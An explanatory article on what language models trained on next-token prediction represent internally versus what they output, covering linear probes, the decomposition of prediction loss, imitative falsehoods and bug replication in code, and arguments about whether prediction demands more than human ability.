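# What a language model trained to predict human text knows but does not say

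## Predicting text, and the difference between what a model outputs and what it holds

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, and score it on how well it predicts each passage. The score rewards matching what the writers wrote, including their guesses, hearsay and mistakes. But to match them well, the model may have to work out things the text never states, such as how much the writer knows or what the right answer would have been. The model could then hold information that never appears in anything it writes, which researchers call hidden or latent knowledge. They disagree about how much of it there is, partly because they look for it in different places.

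### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana" or "aardvark". To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling).

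Training needs a measure of how good the predictions are, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose the passage continues with "Louisiana" and then a full stop, and the model gave these two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit for "Louisiana" and −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits for the full stop, an average of 1.5 bits per token. If a worse model gave "Louisiana" only 1/16, its loss on that token would be 4 bits and its average would be 3. The average over a whole body of text is called the prediction loss, or cross-entropy. Training lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters in small steps. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the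 text is true, so if the writer had put "Mississippi", the model's confidence in "Louisiana" would have increased its loss.

A model that has had only this training, called pre-training, is a base model. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through post-training. They train the model further on example dialogues and use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give responses that score well with human raters, another model or an automatic check.

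*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers start with a text predictor, even though it isn't the final product they want, because accurate prediction takes knowledge. If a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution, a model has to be able to do long multiplication to continue it reliably. To continue the records of many different chess games, it has to have learned the rules of chess.

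### Activations and probes

To get from tokens to probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses a mechanism called attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs each token's vector through a small neural network. The layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. All the numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

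The prediction depends only on the final vector at the last token. One more multiplication turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. So a model can compute something in its middle layers without the result affecting the prediction.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a result. Researchers run the model on many labelled examples, such as statements they know to be true or false, and save the activation vector *h* from one layer each time. They then fit a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the vector, and a constant *b*, so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) comes as close as possible to the right label. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe receives only the activations, never the text, and researchers test it on examples they left out of the fitting. Herrmann and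 Levinstein compare probing to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

### Three places to look

Someone who wants to find out what a model knows can ask it a question and read the answer it samples. They can also compute the probability of any possible answer, including one the model would hardly ever sample. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the preceding tokens. They can also show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "True". Finally, they can fit a probe to the model's activations.

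These places can disagree about a single question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a small post-trained model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and its maker is Volvo Buses. But "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer by hand when the model had not produced it, and scored the candidates in several ways:

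| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers, although it did write the vaguer "Volvo". When it had to check candidate answers, "Volvo Buses" scored highest, tied with the incorrect "BMW Group". The probe, which the researchers had trained on other questions, ranked "Volvo Buses" clearly first and "Volvo" second. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. Of the eight pairs here,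 the probability of writing the answer ranks three correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

This result is easy to overinterpret. The probe ranks the candidates in the right order, but it scores the winner, "Volvo Buses", below one half, so taken alone that answer would be judged "probably wrong". Somebody also had to supply "Volvo Buses" before either the check or the probe could favour it, and recognising an answer among candidates is easier than producing it.

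A yes-or-no task allows a cleaner comparison, because there the candidates are fixed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, judge 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model wrote YES every time, so its text carried no information about which was which. Its probabilities did carry some. If one takes a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the model's score for YES exceeded its score for NO by more on the valid one about 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For a probe on a middle layer the figure was 96%. (Some of that is not logic: with the premises removed, a probe still reached 82%, since an altered conclusion can look odd on its own.)

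Those numbers fall in that order because each step in producing a one-word answer can lose information about the verdict but cannot add any. The model computes its probabilities from its activations, and the program then takes the word from the probabilities. This limit doesn't apply to longer answers, because a model that writes out its reasoning can compute further on what it has written.

Base models show the same split between text and probabilities. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only on classical Chinese. Its perplexity (2 raised to the power of the loss in bits) was 2.39 times as high on invented historical events as on real ones, a difference of about 1.26 bits per token. The model's wording did not reflect this difference. It used more expressions of uncertainty on questions within its knowledge than on questions outside it, because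 such phrases are a stylistic convention in classical texts. Invented events may be improbable for reasons other than being false, so the perplexity figure is not a pure test of factual knowledge, but the model plainly treated the two kinds of event differently.

A model can hold an answer and fail to output it for several reasons. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* lists some of them: a later layer may suppress a token that an earlier layer had promoted, the probability may be spread over many phrasings of the same answer, or post-training may steer the output elsewhere. These look alike from the outside, so telling them apart takes an experiment inside the network, such as disabling a suspected component and checking whether the answer's probability rises.

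### What it means to say that a model knows something

As a working definition that an experiment can test, a model knows something if a stated method can read the information out of it. The claim is stronger if the model also uses that information to produce its output. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees and always depends on the method. For example, the model knows who makes the B58 if we test it with the probe, but not if we go by its sampled text.

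The method also has to be simple. In the logic task, the premises and conclusion determine the verdict, so a powerful enough method could work it out from the prompt without using the model. A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so if it succeeds where similar methods fail on the text alone, the model has probably done most of the computation.

Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran models on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement while copying in activations from the true one, at one layer and token at a time. At some of these locations, the copy shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE,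 which is good evidence that the model was using the information there.

All this is weaker than belief in the ordinary sense. A person who believes that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami will also expect him to live around Miami. Under one of the definitions that *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes from philosophy, a model believes something only if it is confident of it, also believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check related facts. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal representation belief-like only if it is accurate where one would expect the model to be right, coherent across negations and rephrasings, consistent across subjects, and used by the model. They report that the accuracy of one well-known set of probes fell from more than 80% on plain statements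 of common facts to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements.

Belief is held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws on this idea of a standard of correctness and points out that a model can store information without that amounting to knowledge. A representation of what most people accept would be very useful for predicting human text, and it would agree with a representation of what is true on almost any list of settled facts, so a probe fitted to such a list could have found either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) concede that their truth probes might be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, and they use "belief" only as a convenient shorthand.

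Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) holds that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood, because it only generates likely continuations. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system earns the reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth in some domains and some of the time because it helps them do that. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same analogy. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a predictor could track truth and leaves open whether any particular model does.

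Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, including patients who might need a test for kidney disease. From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. This is respectable evidence that the strongest models act as if they had beliefs. But because the method relies on a model's outputs, it cannot detect anything those outputs leave out.

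### What survives post-training

Much of the evidence about hidden knowledge concerns post-trained models, while the argument that prediction requires such knowledge concerns base models. The two can be combined only if post-training leaves most of the knowledge in place. Du and colleagues tested this by mapping where a fact matters in the base and post-trained versions of the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones was also much the same in both versions, but the direction for refusing harmful requests was not. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always had the intended effect. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed, so post-training had also added something new.

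Those models had seven or eight billion parameters, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. But reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained to predict a large part of what people have written, and most of what today's assistants know about the world comes from that earlier training.

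This raises two questions. The first is whether a model must hold more than it expresses to predict people well, or whether it could predict them well with little beyond the habits of the writers it imitates. The second is whether, if it does hold more, anyone can extract it, even when no person can check the answer. Researchers call this second problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

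## Why lowering prediction loss makes a model write like people, errors included

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters only to lower its prediction loss. It therefore favours representing the writer, or the facts, only to the extent that this helps predict what people write. Training can remove part of the loss but not the rest. Separating these two parts shows how much a model can gain from working out who is writing, and why it can become a better predictor without making fewer human mistakes.

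### What the loss consists of

Let *x* stand for the text so far and *y* for a possible next token. In human writing, a text that begins with *x* continues with *y* with some probability *p*(*y*|*x*). The model's estimate of that probability is *q*(*y*|*x*), and the prediction loss *L* is the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*) over text that people wrote. Adding and subtracting log *p* gives, for each token,

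−log *q*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*) + log [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *q*(*y*|*x*)].

Now take the average of both sides over human text. With *X* and *Y* for a context and next token drawn at random from that text, and E for the average over contexts, the result is

*L* = H(*Y*|*X*) + E[KL(*p*‖*q*)].

H(*Y*|*X*) is the conditional entropy of the next token, which measures how uncertain that token remains to someone who knows the true probabilities exactly. It does not depend on the model's estimate *q*, so training cannot lower it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call it the irreducible loss in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, and no model's loss can fall below it.

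KL(*p*‖*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*). It is the extra loss that comes from predicting with *q* when the text follows *p*, and training can reduce it. It is never negative. For any positive number *t*, the natural logarithm ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, and the two are equal only at *t* = 1. With *t* = *q*/*p*, this gives

−KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) ≤ Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* ≤ 0,

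where the sums run over the tokens that people might write next. The divergence is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every one of them.

The loss reaches its minimum only when the model's distribution equals that of human text in every context. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so sampling from such a model token by token produces each passage as often as people write it. If 5% of the people who write about a battle get its date wrong, 5% of the samples about the battle will get it wrong. A model that gave the wrong date a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, because that date appears in human text.

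The floor applies to new text. A model can go below it on its training documents by memorising them, since it can then predict their words without error. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) proves that a model trained until its loss falls below the entropy of its training data predicts new text worse than one that stops at that entropy.

### An example with two kinds of writer

Suppose people write answers to a question with two possible answers. A quarter of the writers are experts, who give the right answer 90% of the time. The others share a misconception and give the right answer only 10% of the time. The right answer then appears in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the texts.

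A predictor that can't distinguish experts from other writers does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.3. Its loss is then −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits. A predictor that can distinguish them can give the right answer a probability of 0.9 for an expert and 0.1 for anyone else. In both cases one outcome has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

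| Predictor | Probability it gives the right answer | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the truth | 0.9 for every writer | 2.37 |
| Has no opinion | 0.5 for every writer | 1.00 |
| Knows the overall rate | 0.3 for every writer | 0.88 |
| Knows the kind of writer | 0.9 for experts, 0.1 for others | 0.47 |

The predictor that is nearly always right about the world has by far the highest loss. Using the kind of writer, rather than only the overall rate, lowers the loss by 0.41 bits, so training favours inferring who is writing. About 0.29 of those bits come from the experts' texts, although experts are the minority, because a predictor that favours the usual misconception does badly on them. To achieve this saving, the predictor also has to identify which of the two answers experts favour.

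Sampling from either of the last two predictors gives the right answer 30% of the time. Matching people's overall rate of error is therefore the easy part, and the remaining 0.41 bits pay for putting the errors in the right texts. And when the writer is not an expert, the better predictor is more confident in the wrong answer, at 90% instead of 70%. (Both statements are about sampling. If a program always takes the most probable answer, the predictor that knows only the overall rate is wrong every time, which is worse than the people it learned from.)

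Whether those 0.41 bits are reducible depends on the context. If nothing in the text hints at the kind of writer, the lowest achievable loss is 0.88 bits. If an earlier sentence reveals this, the lowest achievable loss is 0.47 bits, and a predictor that ignores the sentence has 0.41 bits of reducible loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the information missing from a context into a part that somebody could supply, such as a document or a user's preferences, and a subjective part that has no settled value, such as taste. A writer's expertise belongs to the first part. Majumdar also holds that arithmetic leaves no irreducible uncertainty, because the problem determines the answer. That is true if the target is the correct answer, but some uncertainty remains if the target is what people wrote, because people make mistakes.

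### How close current models are to the floor

The reducible part of the loss appears to be small for the best base models that outsiders can test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it in bits per byte (a byte is about one character of English) to compare models that split text into different tokens. In one test, models predicted educational web text from at most 512 preceding bytes, about a paragraph. In the other, they predicted web pages from August 2026, chosen to lower the chance that the models had trained on them, from up to 1,024 tokens. Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base are large base models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The figures for recent pages are converted here from natural logarithms to bits.

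| | Educational text, 512 bytes | Recent web pages, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated floor | 0.593 | 0.458 (range 0.375 to 0.481) |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.638 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.682 | 0.481 |

On the educational text, Kimi-K2-Base is 0.044 bits per byte above the estimated floor, about 7% of its loss. On the recent pages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base does better, with a gap of about 5%. But the range of estimates for the floor on the recent pages allows any gap from zero to 22%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped that range at the loss DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved, because a floor can't be higher than a loss some model has reached. They call the uncertain floor the most important limitation of their results.

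The uncertainty arises because nobody can observe *p* directly. Estimating it by counting would require many texts that share the same long opening and then continue differently, but almost every long passage occurs only once. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, call such counting computationally infeasible and use trained models instead. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the floor, however, because it includes the model's unknown divergence from *p*. To estimate the floor itself, researchers fit a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and work out where it would level off. But a curve with a slightly lower floor and a slightly slower descent fits the same points almost as well.

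The figures also depend on the kind of text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of passages they had not read, and arrived at about 1 bit per character. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* that measurements with language models are similar, but lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. Badger and Neligeorge give 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on the Pile, a varied collection of text. Comparing these figures with the two floors in the table does not show which model is closer to perfect.

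### Why the floor falls as the context grows

A given kind of text also has no single floor, because H(*Y*|*X*) depends on how much text *X* contains. Extra context can lower this entropy but can't raise it. Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy levels off after about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated his guessing game with four language models and much longer passages. On ordinary web text, the loss per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, it seemed to approach a plateau.

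Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how fast the entropy declines. They assume that the entropy after *n* tokens exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to *n*^(−γ), and they estimate γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Halving the excess therefore takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and about 14 times as much for Wikipedia. The estimates come from fairly short contexts, where the models had nearly converged, so they may not hold for much longer ones. The limiting value is unknown. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge so slowly that the observed trend may not be the final one. Scheibner and colleagues consider it possible that the limit is zero, which would mean that a reader with enough context could predict nearly everything.

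One explanation they offer for the steady decline resembles the example of the two kinds of writer. Some hidden variable may influence a whole document, and each additional sentence lets the predictor estimate it more precisely. They point out that this can't fully explain the decline unless knowing the variable makes text very predictable, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character remaining. Direct links between distant parts of a text would also produce the decline.

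Models learn these long-range regularities late. When Scheibner and colleagues followed a model through training, its loss on short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss on long contexts kept improving slowly. Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation is that a link between tokens a given distance apart can be detected in the training data only if it is stronger than the random noise in the counts, and that noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The distance over which a model can use earlier text therefore grows slowly with its training data. If the best evidence about a writer lies several pages back, a model will probably learn to use it only after it has learned spelling, grammar and common facts.

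### What a small average gap can hide

A gap of 0.044 bits per byte adds up to 22 bits over a 500-byte paragraph. A typical human paragraph is therefore about 2²², or four million, times as probable under the true distribution as under the model.

The average also doesn't show which tokens the gap falls on. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, more and more tokens become almost certain, while a long tail remains hard to predict. English has four to five characters per token, so Kimi-K2-Base's gap is about 0.2 bits per token. If all of it fell on one token in twenty, the model would be 4 bits from the optimum on each of those tokens. It would typically give the token that came next a sixteenth of the probability it should have.

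The benefit of recognising experts could be too small to notice in such an average. Suppose one token in a thousand is an answer like the one in the example. A model whose predictions ignore who is writing would lose 0.41 bits on each such token but only 0.0004 bits per token overall, several hundred times less than the whole estimated gap. A loss close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model makes any particular inference about writers, especially one that rarely matters.

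Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have some evidence about where the gap lies that doesn't depend on the floor. They compared models that differed only in the random choices made in training. If two such models give different probabilities in the same context, at least one of them is wrong. Pooling the predictions of three models with 9.7 billion parameters each lowered the loss on recent pages from an average of 0.644 bits per byte to 0.628, so the models were on average at least 0.016 above the floor. In another family of models, they measured each token's difficulty by a separate model's uncertainty. Larger models agreed with one another much more than smaller ones did on easy tokens, but only a little more on hard ones. This suggests that the remaining gap is increasingly concentrated on hard tokens, although disagreement is not the same as distance from the optimum, because models can share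 an error.

They also tested whether the models' probabilities were too high or too low. They adjusted the predictions of 45 base models using only those predictions, and the loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%. A more elaborate correction might reduce it further. Still, these models seem to resemble the predictor that uses only the overall rate. When they give an outcome a probability of 30%, it happens about 30% of the time, and they mostly lack information that would distinguish one case from another. A model like that can reproduce people's overall rate of error long before it can predict which people will make which errors.

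### Human errors in what models write

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons a model may give a false answer. One is that it has not learned a task well enough. OpenAI's GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough to compute 1241 × 123, and answered 14812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor would make fewer mistakes of this sort. The other reason is that people often write the false answer. A model may say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because that claim is common in human text. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely in the training text, and they expected better predictors to produce more of them.

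TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same model family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

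Part of this trend arises because the test counts "No comment" as truthful, and small models often said something true but irrelevant. The smallest GPT-3 model, for example, answered the question about the mirror by saying that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. But the trend also appeared when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave to fixed true and false answers, where a model can't be evasive. They then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these questions, so it is unlikely that the phrasing caused the larger models' errors on the originals.

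Lin and colleagues kept many of the questions because GPT-3 failed to answer them reliably, so the 58% is weak evidence of how models answer everyday questions. They did not count how often each falsehood occurs in the training text. Their results support the direction of the effect, but not the exact match with human error rates that the mathematics predicts for a perfect model. The models date from 2019 to 2021, and most had no post-training. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would.

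Computer code allows a more direct test, because a bug in the prompt is a clue about the programmer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. Before each task, the researchers gave it example programs, some correct and some with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although its work after the correct ones showed that it could write better code. The difference grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. This would be expected if the bugs made it more likely that a careless programmer had written the code, and if larger models were better at picking up that clue.

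Buggy prompts might also have confused Codex simply because they were unusual. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since public code is full of such bugs. It is also not obvious that larger models would be more confused.

A later result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a program whose first part contained a potential bug. The share of problems they solved on the first attempt fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, lower than when they were given no partial program. But here the bug was part of the program itself, so even a flawless continuation would fail unless it worked around the bug. The researchers suspect that the models overlooked the small change and continued as if the code were normal, in which case they were not imitating a careless programmer.

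In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code up to each faulty line, and had them write that line. They compared the result with both the original bug and its later correction. In one case a programmer had needed data from two shapes, p1 and p2, but had used p1 twice, and GPT-3.5 did the same. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the programmer's, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time where programmers had made these mistakes, compared with 30% in ordinary code.

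Some of the seven models were post-trained, so post-training had not removed the effect. But the bugs come from a well-known public collection, and the models may have memorised some of the faulty lines. Memorising a bug lowers the loss on the file that contains it, as predicting the bug from its surroundings would, but it doesn't help with new code. The exact matches therefore show that models repeat human errors, but not that they can anticipate new ones. The Codex experiment is better evidence that they can, because its researchers designed the bugs themselves and the model wrote worse code for a different task.

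## Why predicting a writer can take more ability than the writer has

Predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it, because the writer often has information or time that the predictor lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a language model's ability therefore need not be limited to that of the people whose mistakes it reproduces.

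### Texts that are easy to write and hard to predict

Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the list only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8051 to predict 83. Predicting 97 then takes only a division. If the primes have about 300 digits each, no publicly known method can factor the product in a practical amount of time, and a model that can only guess among primes of that length has a loss of about 1,000 bits. All of that loss is reducible in principle, because a number has only one set of prime factors. If the list gave the primes first, nobody could predict them, but predicting the product would take only one multiplication.

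A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, its hash. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but designers choose the function so that the only way to recover the text from the hash is to try one text after another. Anyone can fill a page with hashes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first, but a model that reads the hash first has to break the function to predict the text. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could pass that test as the writer does, by choosing a text and then computing its hash. A language model can't do this, because it is scored on how well it predicts the text that actually followed the hash.

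Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, while a model that has read only their methods has to forecast the result. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a similar example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. Even a perfect model would have some loss when predicting experimental results, though, because chance affects them.

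Yudkowsky's last case is an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes and can play those mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 27 + 35 = 52. The pupil only has to apply the faulty method, but the actress must first work out what it is from earlier answers. She could do both without knowing the right answer, which she needs only if she also has to predict pupils who can add.

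These cases have a common form. Let *z* stand for what the writer knows and the reader does not, such as the primes or the measured result. The probability of the next words *y* after the text *x* is

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every possible *z*. The writer already has *z* and needs only the last factor. The predictor also needs *p*(*z*|*x*), which means reasoning backwards from the text to what produced it. It has little time to do so. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse, but a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token.

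### What the argument establishes

Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that models trained on human text aren't limited to human ability, but rejects this comparison. Part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything anyone could understand about the observable universe. To discover the Higgs boson, for example, physicists needed a predictive model of what their detectors would record from a vast number of particle collisions. With no limit on how accurate the predictions can be, predicting one's sensory input is therefore about as hard as predicting the internet.

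Yudkowsky's sentence compares perfect performance of the model's task with ordinary performance of the human one. If both tasks are judged by realistic standards, neither is clearly harder. GPT-4 predicts web text better than people can, but it can't do what a brain does with its senses. Kulveit also points out that a hard task doesn't make whoever attempts it more capable. For example, offering someone a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP in five minutes won't make them smarter.

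Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. Later in the discussion of the post, he affirmed a narrower claim, that predicting human text is harder than predicting it as well as a human does. Kulveit's criticism of the original wording seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim, which follows from how the loss divides into an irreducible part and the model's divergence from human text. A model with exactly one person's abilities would still diverge from that text in many places, so further improvement would lower its loss.

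Whether training produces the ability that the objective rewards is a separate question. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied it with number sequences that are easy to generate. Each sequence comes from a pseudorandom generator, which keeps a hidden number *s*. At each step, the generator replaces *s* with the remainder of *as* + *c* on division by *m*, and outputs a scrambled part of the result. A program that has *s*, *a* and *c* can compute the next output in a few operations. Tao and Barkeshli trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on the outputs alone, and tested them with values of *a* and *c* that had not occurred in training.

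The transformers learned to predict these sequences with more than 90% accuracy after seeing about ½√*m* numbers, which is 128 for *m* = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for *m* = 2²². But for *m* of 2²⁰ or more, the loss hardly fell within the training budget unless the training data also included sequences from smaller generators. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library, has *m* = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held, a model would have to see 2⁶³ numbers, or about nine billion billion, to predict the next one as accurately. Training can therefore teach a model to infer a hidden process that is much harder to predict than to run, but rewarding the model for this doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do it.

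The training objective also doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models thought as people do, since their task is different. Kulveit expects something more mixed. A model has limited computation, and the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. Trying to predict random errors would waste capacity. A reviewer of the post objected to its title because the argument shows that the training task is prediction, but not that the resulting model is best described as a predictor.

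On narrow tasks, researchers have found that models use methods quite unlike the writer's. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, studied a simpler kind of generator and found that models had learned to factor *m*, which the generator itself never does. Astral Codex Ten describes research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. Someone typing a page starts a new line when the old one is full, but Claude has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. It represents such quantities as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Both tasks have a neat mathematical solution, however. When text comes from human reasoning, emulating that reasoning may well take less computation than using a different method.

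### People and models guessing the next token

Language models passed people at predicting ordinary web text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict random passages one token at a time, showing them the correct token after each guess. The participants averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 reached 56% on the same collection of text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%.

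Some of this gap may come from the tokens, because people don't naturally think in pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do.

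To compare prediction loss as well as accuracy, the researchers ran a second experiment with 54 people. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so they showed each person the true next token beside one drawn from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was to be the true one. Let *h*(*x*|*c*) be a person's probability for token *x* after the context *c*. These probabilities add up to 1, so dividing the sum by *h*(*y*|*c*) gives the probability of the true token *y* in terms of ratios alone:

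*h*(*y*|*c*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*|*c*) / *h*(*y*|*c*)].

A weighted sample of tokens *x* is enough to estimate the sum. By this measure, people again did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because participants could choose among only eleven probabilities, some found the scoring hard to understand, and poor calibration would have looked like poor prediction.

People nevertheless write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor must weigh every plausible one, including some that depend on obscure facts. The same asymmetry appears in Yudkowsky's cases, but here it arises in everyday text.

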